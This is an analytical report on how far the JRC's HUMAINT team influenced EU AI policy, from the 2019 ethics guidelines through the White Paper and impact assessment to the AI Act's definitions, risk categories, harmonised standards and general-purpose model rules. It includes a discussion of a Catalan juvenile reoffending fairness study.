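# HUMAINT's influence on EU AI policy, from the ethics guidelines to the AI Act

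## What HUMAINT is and how its influence can be tested

HUMAINT, short for Human Behaviour and Machine Intelligence, is a research team at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and advise the Commission on AI policy for the European Union (EU). The team began in 2018 as a temporary project under Emilia Gómez, a computer scientist who still leads it. That year the Commission began work on a common European approach to AI, which led in 2024 to the AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. On a timeline from AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe, the JRC claims that its research played an "instrumental role" in the Act's terminology and risk classification. But HUMAINT is one of several JRC teams that worked on AI in those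 years, and research can affect a law in more than one way.

### From three-year project to established team

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) set up its Centre for Advanced Studies in 2016 for research that might fall outside its ordinary policy support. *Centre for Advanced Studies*, a brochure on the centre's projects, says its purpose is to help the JRC "better inform and influence" regulation in response to new social problems. Influencing regulation was therefore a declared aim of the centre before HUMAINT existed. A senior scientist typically leads each project for at most three years, after which the JRC may take the work into its core research.

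*Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, a late 2017 announcement from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, describes a three-year project in Seville for which the JRC was still recruiting. Gómez came from music information retrieval, the field that builds software to analyse and search recordings. She says she moved from modelling how people describe music to studying how AI affects human behaviour.

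The project held its launch workshop on 5–6 March 2018 at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. According to the university's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, participants were to draw up a roadmap on human and machine intelligence, the effects of algorithms on thinking and decision making, and "evaluation and regulation needs". An outside participant's account, UnBias' *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI*, lists three goals for the whole project: to understand machine and human intelligence scientifically, to analyse how algorithms influence human abilities and decisions, and to identify challenges for policymakers. *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018), a working paper with 26 authors, reports the workshop's outcome. The Commission had no draft AI law at this point,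 and regulation was one item on a mostly scientific agenda.

The early research covered four areas, which the Joint Research Centre describes in its brochure. In criminal justice, the researchers used assessments of defendants in Catalonia to look for discrimination in both human and algorithmic decisions. On employment, they linked fields of AI research to the cognitive abilities each field imitates, and those abilities to the tasks that make up a job, to identify the occupations AI was most likely to transform. They also studied how children worked with social robots, looking first at problem solving and then at trust. In music, they studied automated recommendation and composition. None of this work involved drafting law, and although a finding that an algorithm discriminates can support the case for a law, it does not settle how the law should define an AI system or which uses it should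 restrict.

HUMAINT's remit has since moved closer to policy. The Joint Research Centre's page *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, updated in March 2026, lists methods for trustworthy AI and "scientific contributions to EU AI policies" among the team's priorities. The systems the team studies now include recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving.

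Gómez's speaker profile at CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, names two laws that the team supports: the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that their services create. HUMAINT does its supporting work as part of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the Commission launched in April 2023. ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026) lists inspections of platforms' algorithms among the centre's activities. Such inspections help officials enforce an existing law, which is different from helping them write one.

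### A science service inside the Commission

The JRC is a directorate-general, or department, of the European Commission. On its *Joint Research Centre* page, the Commission describes the JRC's task as providing "independent, evidence-based knowledge and science" in support of EU policies. The JRC began under the Euratom Treaty, which explains its long experience in nuclear research, and it now works on almost every area of EU policy.

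This position affects what counts as evidence of influence. HUMAINT's researchers share an employer with the officials, unlike a university group, which has to reach them from outside. The directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology (DG Connect), which prepared the AI Act proposal, also developed AI Watch jointly with the JRC. Contact between scientists and drafters is therefore easy, and much of it may leave no public record. But the possibility of contact is weak evidence of influence, because it exists for every JRC team.

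A report from the Joint Research Centre (JRC) does not state Commission policy, even though the Commission publishes it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022), for example, includes a notice that its output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission". *JRC Essentials* has a similar notice. A proposal in a HUMAINT paper is the researchers' own until the Commission adopts it, so the policy documents are the place to look for influence.

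### The policy and the seven requirements

A group of outside experts presented the first of those documents, the ethics guidelines, in April 2019. In February 2020 the Commission issued a White Paper with options for regulation. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, together with an impact assessment, the staff document that sets out the evidence and policy options behind a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then changed the text. The Act was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. The last documents are harmonised standards, European technical standards that give companies a presumption of compliance once the Commission has officially published the reference. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management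 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the first of them to October 2026.

The authors of the 2019 guidelines were the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG). The Commission appointed its 52 members from academia, industry and civil society on 14 June 2018, as Branigan (2018), in *European Commission Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, Launches AI Alliance*, reported. The group published a first draft that December and received more than 500 comments on it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements that the final text sets for AI systems:

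1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and look after the quality of data and access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
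5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not neglect the environment.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can seek redress.

Several of these are HUMAINT's own subjects. The AI Watch timeline lists fairness, diversity and transparency as special concerns of the project from its first year, and the team now works on human oversight too. This overlap is weak evidence of HUMAINT's influence, because so many people were using the same vocabulary. The UnBias account also records that on 9 March 2018, three days after the HUMAINT workshop, the Commission's advisory group on ethics published a set of principles for AI drawn from the EU treaties and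 the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The HLEG had that text to work from, as well as its members' own expertise and the comments on its draft.

HUMAINT's ideas could have reached the AI Act through the HLEG's guidelines, even if HUMAINT had no direct contact with the people who drafted the law. AI Watch describes the Act's approach as based on a subset of the guidelines' seven requirements. The Act allows high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect safety or fundamental rights, only if they meet set conditions.

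### Three kinds of influence and four tests

"Influence" can mean at least three things here. Research is used as evidence when a policy document cites it to support a claim. It shapes policy when it changes the content of a definition, category or requirement. It supports application when it helps people interpret or apply a rule whose content is already set.

A footnote citing HUMAINT's work is enough to establish that it was used as evidence, but not that it shaped the rule, since the drafters may have settled on the rule first and looked for a suitable reference afterwards. Support for application is usually easy to recognise from its date and purpose. It can help the companies and regulators who have to work with a law, and it may influence later amendments or standards, but it cannot have determined what the existing law requires.

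Shaping is the strongest claim and the hardest to establish. Four tests apply to it:

1. The research came first. The researchers had published it, or had demonstrably given it to the drafters, before the drafters settled the text.
2. The wording or structure matches. The resemblance has to be specific, such as an unusual definition or the same division into categories. A shared interest in fairness is not enough.
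3. A document records a channel to the drafters. This could be a citation, the minutes of a meeting, or an acknowledgement by the officials concerned.
4. No other source explains the result equally well. Other candidates include earlier laws, international organisations, the HLEG and responses to public consultations.

The tests carry different weight. Timing can rule out a claim of influence but can't confirm one. It can also reveal cases where policy influenced research. For example, the AI Watch timeline includes a 2022 article on facial processing in which JRC researchers applied the seven requirements and the risk levels of the AI Act, so the policy came first. A missing channel weakens a claim less, because officials in the same institution may consult each other without leaving a public document. Shaping is then possible but unproven. The version of the text also matters, since a match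 with the 2021 proposal may disappear in the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted.

Suppose, as an invented example, that HUMAINT published a study in 2018 that sorted talking toys into three classes: those that only respond to speech, those that store it, and those that send it to the manufacturer. A Commission proposal in 2021 then used the same classes, and minutes from 2020 show that the study's lead author had presented them to the officials who wrote the proposal. The dates, the structure and the channel would all support the claim that HUMAINT shaped the proposal, and this would be the best explanation if the classes had no other likely source. But if a consumer organisation had proposed the same classes in 2017, the officials could just as well have taken them from there, and the claim would fail the last test.

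Changing the invented facts slightly gives examples of the other two kinds of influence. If the officials had cited the study only for the share of toys that store speech, that would be "use as evidence". If HUMAINT had published a guide in 2025 that helped manufacturers work out the class of their toys, that would be "support for application".

### Whose research it was

All four tests assume that the research was HUMAINT's, but the Joint Research Centre's (JRC's) own accounts often leave this unclear. The JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) credits the JRC as a whole with helping policymakers define AI systems and general-purpose AI. Its *Transparency & oversight* page credits "our teams" with advice on definitions, cybersecurity, liability and standardisation. The AI Watch timeline lists the start of HUMAINT alongside a taxonomy of AI and estimates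 of AI investment, without identifying the team responsible for each.

AI Watch and HUMAINT are distinct but easy to confuse. AI Watch does its research on trustworthy AI with HUMAINT, and the OECD speaker biography *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez* describes HUMAINT as a contributor to AI Watch. Dates also need checking, because the AI Watch page on trustworthy AI puts the AI Act proposal in 2020, a year too early. An error of that size could reverse the result of the timing test.

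From here on, this report therefore treats a publication as HUMAINT's only after checking who wrote it and which team they belonged to at the time. Some documents make this check possible. *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021), a brochure with seven named authors, presents the project as their own research. *Human and machine behavior* (Gómez Gutierrez, Hupont Torres and Escobar Planas, 2023) gives HUMAINT as its authors' research group.

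The report on children's rights by Charisi and colleagues is a typical mixed case. It too has seven authors, who list three JRC units between them (digital economy, cybersecurity, and human capital and employment). Three of the seven, Charisi, Escobar-Planas and Gómez, also wrote the 2021 HUMAINT brochure. The report is therefore joint JRC work with HUMAINT authors and cannot be credited to HUMAINT alone.

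Gómez's name on a publication is not enough to attribute it to HUMAINT either. *Unpacking the path to trust and excellence* (Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, 2026), a brief on the history of EU AI policy, lists Gómez among its nine authors, but Gómez also has many academic publications on music. Where the JRC names neither authors nor a team, this report credits the work to the JRC.

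## HUMAINT research in the ethics guidelines, the White Paper and the impact assessment

HUMAINT's research is most visible in the White Paper of February 2020, where the Commission cites a study of young offenders in Catalonia to illustrate bias. HUMAINT has no documented role in the earlier ethics guidelines. The main text of the 2021 impact assessment cites other JRC reports, but not the Catalan study.

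### The ethics guidelines

No known record shows that HUMAINT reached the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) through any of the routes open to it: a member, an observer, a comment on the draft guidelines, or the trial of the group's assessment list, a set of questions that helps companies apply the seven requirements.

The European Commission later described the group's work in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and its *Impact Assessment* (2021). The *White Paper* mentions non-EU organisations and several governmental observers, while the *Impact Assessment* mentions the comments on the draft. Both report that over 350 organisations tried out the assessment list, without naming them. Neither describes a role for HUMAINT or the JRC. HUMAINT may have commented on the draft or joined the trial, but it would have been one of hundreds of participants.

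According to the European Commission, a key result of the trial was that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The AI Act proposal made all three mandatory for high-risk systems. This is a documented case of practical experience affecting policy, but nothing links it to HUMAINT's research. The Catalan study came too late to influence the guidelines, because the researchers presented it in June 2019, two months after the HLEG had finished them.

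The guidelines' influence on HUMAINT's research is easier to document than the reverse. The 2022 article on facial processing, for example, came out three years after the guidelines. The dates show that HUMAINT borrowed at least the list of seven requirements, though a reader who knew only its later work could easily conclude that it had supplied the vocabulary.

### The study of young offenders in Catalonia

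Songül Tolan, Marius Miron, Emilia Gómez and Carlos Castillo presented *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019) at the International Conference on AI and Law, where it won a best paper award. The study was part of HUMAINT's early work on criminal justice.

The researchers asked whether software that learns from past cases predicts reoffending better than an established professional method, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), and whether it is as fair. In SAVRY, an assessor rates a young person on 24 risk factors, such as earlier violence, and six protective factors, such as strong social support, and then makes an overall judgement. The researchers trained machine learning models on records from the Catalan juvenile justice system and compared the results of both methods with what the young people had gone on to do.

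The machine learning models were slightly more accurate than SAVRY. The researchers took pairs of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, and measured how often each method gave the higher risk score to the one who reoffended. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. SAVRY scored 0.64 and the models reached 0.71, so the models ranked about seven more pairs in every hundred correctly.

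SAVRY was generally fair across three fairness measures, while the models tended to discriminate against males, foreigners and people of particular nationalities. Among those who did not reoffend, the models wrongly classed foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as they did Spanish nationals. Leaving sex and nationality out of the training data did not solve the problem, because other information in a person's record can stand in for them.

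The comparison between foreigners and Spanish nationals uses the false positive rate:

*false positive rate = people wrongly classed as high risk ÷ all people who did not reoffend*

In an invented example, a model classed as high risk 36 of 200 Spanish nationals who did not reoffend and 34 of 100 foreigners who did not reoffend. The false positive rate is 36 ÷ 200, or 18%, for Spanish nationals and 34 ÷ 100, or 34%, for foreigners. Although the model wrongly classed slightly fewer foreigners as high risk in total, a foreigner who did not reoffend was 1.9 times as likely to be wrongly classed as a Spanish national who did not. In a justice system, this error could lead to closer supervision or a harsher decision for someone who posed no risk.

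### The box in the White Paper

The European Commission cites the study in a box on page 11 of the White Paper. According to the box, some algorithms for predicting reoffending can show "gender and racial bias", giving different probabilities for women and men or for nationals and foreigners. Below it, the Commission cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that some facial analysis programs made few errors when identifying the gender of lighter-skinned men but many when identifying the gender of darker-skinned women.

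The box's summary of the Catalan study is broadly right but loosely worded. The study compared nationalities, which are not the same as races. The box also doesn't mention that the gender bias was against males. A reader could easily assume the opposite, because the White Paper's example of biased data on the same page is a system that works badly for women after training mainly on data from men.

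The phrase about different predicted probabilities is a more serious problem, because such a difference does not prove that a model is unfair. Suppose the example above also included 100 Spanish nationals and 100 foreigners who did reoffend. A different model labels 70% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders as high risk, whatever their nationality. It gives this label to 110 of the 300 Spanish nationals (37%) and 90 of the 200 foreigners (45%). The overall shares differ because a larger proportion of the foreigners in this example reoffended, but the false positive rate is 20% for both groups. Tolan and colleagues found a difference in the errors, which is stronger evidence of unfairness than the difference the box describes.

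The box also omits the Catalan study's finding that the software was less fair than SAVRY, a structured human assessment used in the same justice system. In the surrounding text, the European Commission concedes that human decisions are subject to bias too, but argues that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, without the social controls that govern human behaviour. The finding would have supported the Commission's case against the objection that a biased algorithm might still be an improvement on biased officials. As described in the box, the study shows only that software can be biased.

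The citation supports only that limited point. It appears in the part of the White Paper that defines the problem, where the Commission argues that AI can endanger fundamental rights and that the EU should examine whether its laws are adequate. The argument does not depend on the Catalan study, because Buolamwini and Gebru also document bias, and the Commission cites research from the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, on the range of rights at stake. But the White Paper singles out law enforcement and the judiciary as areas where AI may affect citizens' rights most directly, and HUMAINT's study provided a European example from one of them.

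By the tests set out earlier, the drafters used the study as evidence. The study came first and the citation shows that it reached them, but the box contains no definition, category or requirement that they could have taken from it. By 2020, a general concern about biased algorithms could have come from many other sources.

The White Paper also supports its call to fill skills shortages with a link to a JRC publication on advanced digital skills. The reference lists no authors or team, so the publication counts as JRC work rather than HUMAINT's.

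### JRC reports in the impact assessment

Three of the 294 footnotes in the main text of the impact assessment cite JRC reports. The European Commission names the JRC alone or with a partner in these footnotes, so identifying the individual authors requires checking the reports themselves.

| JRC report | Claim it supports | HUMAINT link |
|---|---|---|
| *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) | The definition of AI is highly contested | Gómez is one of six authors |
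| *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (2018) | AI can bring risks as well as benefits | Gómez and Tolan are among about 20 authors |
| *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), with the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Weak cybersecurity can directly endanger physical safety | Neither Gómez nor Tolan is an author |

The strict count for HUMAINT is therefore zero, or two if joint reports with HUMAINT authors are included. This covers only the main text, not the annexes in a separate Part 2, which contain the Commission's sources for its list of high-risk uses.

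The three reports play modest roles, and none of the passages that cite them sets out a requirement. The Commission uses the report on definitions to show disagreement, then bases its own definition on one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It cites the 2018 report in a "see also" after a longer reference to SIENNA, an EU-funded research project on human rights and AI. The cybersecurity report supports one sentence about systems that combine software with physical machinery.

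Footnote 93 describes the evidence behind the Commission's list of six problems with AI: the public consultation on the White Paper, other contacts with stakeholders, a European Parliament resolution, conclusions from the member states, the work of international organisations and "secondary literature". It does not mention the JRC, but this is weak evidence against the JRC's influence. JRC reports could fall under secondary literature, and the footnote also omits the outside study that the Commission had paid for and used heavily.

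The footnotes on HUMAINT's own subjects are more revealing. Three of the four areas of its early research come up in the impact assessment, and in each of them the European Commission cites other people's work:

- **Reoffending:** The examples are ProKid, a discontinued Amsterdam tool for assessing the risk that children and young people would offend, and the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, an American risk assessment tool. ProKid used postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.
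- **Children:** For the risk that AI could manipulate children, the sources include a 2018 experiment on group pressure from robots, work from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and an article from UNICEF. HUMAINT's studies of children and social robots do not appear.
- **Employment:** The discussion of jobs relies on a separate expert group on labour markets and a report requested by Jean-Claude Juncker, the former Commission president. HUMAINT's research on the occupations most open to change by AI is absent.

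The omission of the Catalan study is especially striking because the Commission already knew it. The White Paper's box cited two studies, HUMAINT's and Buolamwini and Gebru's research on facial analysis. The impact assessment refers to Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades project but not to HUMAINT's study. That study was relevant to the Commission's warning that apparently neutral information can act as a substitute for a protected characteristic, since the Catalan models had discriminated without using such characteristics in training. The explanation may be mundane, such as a different drafter who had read different research. Still, if the study had shaped the Commission's thinking on discrimination, it would probably have appeared in the Commission's fullest account of the subject.

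The last mention of the JRC concerns the period after the law takes effect. To measure the law's effects, the Commission planned to monitor the AI market with data from several sources, including the JRC through AI Watch. The proposed indicators include investment in AI, the share of companies using it and public trust. The passage does not mention HUMAINT.

### From seven requirements to five

The impact assessment also explains where the requirements for high-risk systems came from. The European Commission says it derived five of them from the HLEG's guidelines:

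1. Data governance and data quality
2. Traceability and documentation
3. Transparency and provision of information
4. Human oversight
5. Accuracy, robustness and security

The Commission dropped societal and environmental well-being because it considered the principle too vague for a legal act. It left out privacy because data protection law already covered it. It also removed the separate heading for accountability and put that principle into practice through documentation and other obligations.

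Fairness, the subject closest to HUMAINT's early work, also no longer had its own heading. The Commission expected the data requirement to reduce discrimination by making data better and more representative. Diversity and accessibility became possible topics for voluntary codes of conduct for companies with lower-risk systems.

This history makes a strong HUMAINT influence on the requirements less likely. If the team had shaped them, its influence would most probably show in the treatment of fairness. The Catalan study suggests that discrimination can persist after developers remove sensitive information, and that a system's error rates should therefore be tested for different groups. A requirement to compare false positive rates would have specifically matched HUMAINT's research, but the five headings contain nothing so specific. The Commission credits the guidelines, their trial by more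 than 350 organisations and similar principles from international bodies.

### The outside study

The Commission took its cost figures from an outside study. DG Connect, the directorate-general that prepared the AI Act proposal, commissioned it from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated what the proposed law would cost companies. They also reviewed the risks of AI, compared policies in other countries, and analysed the consultation on the White Paper, including 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers.

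The European Commission uses their work throughout the impact assessment. It states that the estimates in its section on compliance costs come from the study's fourth chapter. It also refers readers to the study for a broader analysis of fundamental rights and reports how many of the 408 position papers discussed particular measures.

The cost estimate shows how much of the argument depended on the study. For an average AI system, the maximum cost to the supplier was €2,763 for the data requirement, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for providing information. The total is €10,780, which the Commission rounds to about €10,000. It then lowers the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies would do some of this work anyway. It puts this extra cost at roughly 4–5% of an assumed development cost of €170,000, although the figures give 3.5–4.1%.

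The Commission then applied the percentage to the whole market. With AI investment in the EU of up to €65 billion in 2025, rules for every AI system would cost about €3 billion. The Commission assumed that only 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million. Checking compliance would add about €100 million for high-risk systems, or €1–3 billion for all systems. The Commission therefore rejected rules for all AI as disproportionate, and preferred binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest.

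The consultants' figures were the Commission's only numerical basis for calling one option much cheaper than another. No JRC report cited in the main text had a comparable role, and removing the three JRC footnotes would not have changed the Commission's comparison of options.

Even so, the study did not determine the requirements. Renda and colleagues calculated the cost of activities that the proposed law would require, so they needed the five requirements before they could begin. The preference for regulating only high-risk systems also predated the study. In the consultation on the White Paper, 42.5% of respondents had supported limiting new requirements to such systems, while 30.6% had doubts. The consultants' figures gave the Commission a justification for that approach, and perhaps more confidence in it.

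The difference between the consultants and HUMAINT is partly due to the type of document. An impact assessment has to compare the costs and benefits of different options, and HUMAINT had not studied the cost of regulation. Its expertise was more relevant to the earlier question of whether AI systems can treat people unfairly, and the Commission cited it on that question in 2020.

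## HUMAINT and the AI Act's definitions, risk categories and standards

The JRC claims on the AI Watch timeline that it played an "instrumental role" in the AI Act's terminology and risk classification, but it names no study to support this. Other sources explain the Act's terms and risk categories better than HUMAINT's research does. The team's involvement is easier to document after December 2023, once Parliament and the Council had agreed on the law and the Commission needed help applying it.

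### The definition of an AI system

The JRC published a definition of AI in February 2020, 14 months before the Commission proposed the Act. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which Gómez co-wrote, starts from the HLEG's definition and turns it into a taxonomy of research fields with keywords for each. The core fields are reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception.

| Text | What counts as AI |
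|---|---|
| HLEG, 2019 | A human-designed system that perceives its surroundings through data, reasons about them and chooses the best action for a complex goal |
| OECD, 2019 | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
| JRC, 2020 | Research fields, each with a list of keywords |
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | Software that uses a listed technique and generates outputs for human-defined objectives |
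| AI Act, 2024 | A machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs |

The JRC wrote its definition for monitoring AI rather than regulating it. AI Watch uses the keywords to find companies and publications that probably deal with AI, and a few mistakes hardly matter in a count of thousands. A legal definition has to make clear whether the rules cover a particular product.

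The proposal's wording is much closer to the OECD's. Both contain the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives" and list predictions, recommendations and decisions that influence an environment. The strongest evidence of the JRC's influence is the proposal's list of techniques, which included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and search and optimisation methods. Several of these also appear in the JRC's taxonomy. However, the HLEG had already named machine learning, knowledge representation, search and optimisation in 2019, so the drafters could have taken them from there. Parliament and the Council later removed the list, and only machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches remain, in an explanatory passage at the start of the Act.

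The final definition moved even closer to the OECD's. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) traces it to the OECD's 2019 principles, but the requirement that a system "infers, from the input it receives" how to produce outputs comes from the OECD's November 2023 revision, a month before the political agreement.

The Joint Research Centre's *Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, from October 2021, incorporated the legal definition that the Commission had proposed in April. HUMAINT's own work on vocabulary also came after the proposal. *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estevez Almenzar, Fernandez Llorca and colleagues, 2022) collects existing definitions and adds new ones where the researchers found none.

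### General-purpose AI and foundation models

HUMAINT had another chance to influence the Act's terms during the negotiations, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council added the term "general purpose AI system" in December 2022. In June 2023 Parliament added "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had coined for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

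Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared these terms across the Commission, Council and Parliament texts. They concluded that a definition of "foundation model" should rest on the model's general-purpose capabilities, measured by standardised evaluations. The publisher's reference number for the article suggests 2024, but the JRC's catalogue dates it July 2026. Either way, the article was published too late to influence the agreement of December 2023. But the researchers were analysing drafts from before the agreement, so they could have shared their conclusions with negotiators earlier.

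Gabriele Mazzini, one of the four authors, was well placed to pass them on because he led the drafting of the AI Act proposal at DG Connect. His name on the article is good evidence that HUMAINT's leader had direct contact with someone who wrote the law.

The content matches only in part. The Act requires that a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which are the kind of capabilities the researchers had in mind. But it does not require a standardised evaluation, and one of its recitals (explanatory passages) uses size instead, so that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Act's wording is also closer to other sources. Parliament's text of June 2023 already referred to generality and a wide range of tasks, and the phrase "self-supervision at scale"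 comes from the Stanford researchers' 2021 definition.

Fernandez Llorca and colleagues also argued in the article that a definition of AI systems that lists "content" among the outputs already covers generative AI. The final definition lists content, but so did the Commission's 2021 proposal, which means the wording is not evidence of the article's influence. HUMAINT's influence on the general-purpose terms is therefore more plausible than its influence on the definition of an AI system, but it is unproven.

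### The four risk categories

The Act has four risk categories, which the Commission summarises in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the prohibited and high-risk uses:

1. Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice.
2. High risk: the system must meet set requirements. It is either part of a product under EU safety law, or has a use on the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement.
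3. Transparency risk: people must know, for example, that they are looking at a deepfake.
4. Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no special requirements.

The idea of grading AI by risk was public well before the proposal. In October 2019 the German Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, recommended five levels. Systems with negligible potential for harm would face no special rules. The next three levels would bring increasingly strict controls, from transparency duties to approval before use and continuous supervision. Systems with an untenable potential for harm would be fully or partially banned. The European Commission described this scheme in its White Paper four months later, so the Commission's drafters knew about it.

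Under the White Paper's own test, an AI system was high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use also made such risks likely. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but normally not the second. The Commission proposed to treat recruitment software and remote biometric identification as high-risk in any sector, and both are now in Annex III of the AI Act. The Act's other route to high-risk status, through product safety law, builds on rules that already required checks on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

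The JRC had no comparable scheme before the proposal. For 2020, AI Watch lists JRC research on jobs, fairness in criminal justice and the technological readiness of AI. These studies examine AI's effects and maturity rather than sorting its uses by legal risk.

If any HUMAINT study influenced the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, it was probably the one on young offenders, because the list includes systems that assess a person's risk of reoffending. The study predated the list and the Commission knew of it, but relied on COMPAS and ProKid instead in the impact assessment. The study may have made officials more confident that this use belonged on the list, but they had other reasons to put it there.

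### Sixty uses of facial processing

Hupont Torres, Tolan and Gómez, who wrote the 2022 article on facial processing with a fourth researcher, also appear on HUMAINT publications. The four researchers wanted to know which facial processing systems were in use and how the proposed Act would classify them.

The researchers began with 12 technical tasks, such as detecting a face or recognising an expression, and searched for papers from 2012 to 2021. Of the 37,194 they found, only 211 described a specific application and tested or deployed it. They also examined the products of 183 companies. An application qualified if at least three papers or one company's product supported it. They identified 60 applications: 20 for identifying people, 7 for sorting people into categories such as age, 18 for recognising emotions and 15 others. They assigned each a risk level based on their own reading of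 the AI Act proposal as of June 2022.

Only the identification group included uses that the proposal might ban, mainly live remote identification by the police. Most emotion recognition fell into the transparency category, but the classification could change with the setting. A company that used software to read facial expressions when testing an advertisement would only have had to inform the viewers. If it used the same software in job interviews, the system would also have counted as recruitment software and therefore as high-risk.

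Both classifications are now out of date. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission counts job interviews as part of the workplace. Emotion recognition elsewhere, including in the advertising test, is high-risk.

The article appeared in time to affect these amendments, but it was written to apply the proposed categories, not to change them. The EU's data protection authorities are a more likely source of the change, since they had already called in June 2021 for a general ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions such as health.

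The article's discussion of data is slightly more likely to have influenced the Act. The proposal required training data to be "free of errors". The researchers pointed out that even a large, automatically cleaned set of 42 million face images could contain over four million wrong labels. The final Act requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible", which fits their finding. However, companies had made the same objection, and no known document connects the new wording to HUMAINT.

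### Comparing standards with the law

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. Developers must ensure human oversight, for instance, but the law doesn't specify the tests or procedures. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21.

JRC researchers started comparing standards with the AI Act soon after it was proposed. To help plan a European standards programme, *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi, 2021) surveyed standards that European and international organisations had published or were developing. It first matched groups of standards with the proposed requirements in outline, then examined the matches in more depth and looked for requirements that the standards did not adequately cover.

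The Joint Research Centre published two more analyses in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* assessed specifications from the IEEE, an international engineering association, and found that several were highly relevant to the Act and that some filled gaps from earlier analyses. It has a separate section on bias assessment and mitigation, a long-standing HUMAINT subject. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* examined JTC 21's plans. It found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that the committee already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.

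A standard can cover some of the Act's requirements and still serve a different purpose. International standards on risk management generally help an organisation deal with risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could follow such a standard carefully and still overlook a person its system had unfairly rejected.

HUMAINT's share of this work is smaller than the JRC's. Tolan, Charisi and Gómez co-wrote the IEEE analysis with seven others. None of the seven people listed in HUMAINT's 2021 brochure co-wrote the 2021 survey or the work plan analysis, although some of their authors could have joined the team later.

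The Joint Research Centre (JRC) offered its findings to the standards writers as independent expert input. This was a documented attempt to influence the standards, and it could have worked because the committee, JTC 21, had not yet finished them. But JTC 21 works by consensus among many participants and, according to a later JRC brief, can adopt existing work from the international bodies ISO and IEC. If a JRC recommendation matches a clause in a finished standard, both could easily have come from the same ISO or IEC document.

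Progress on the standards has been slow. The Commission formally requested them in May 2023, before the Act became law. In February 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* still listed them as under preparation, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, followed only in October.

### Advice on general-purpose models

The JRC's best-documented contribution concerns the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Fernandez Llorca and Gómez, who edited *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), write in their introduction that the JRC had supported the legislative process since 2020 and studied the general-purpose rules internally after the December 2023 agreement. From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts in close collaboration with the AI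 Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) announced the six resulting reports in October 2025 in its *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). They cover training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), ways to recognise a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks, and a model's reach. The editors stress that the recommendations are the outside experts' own.

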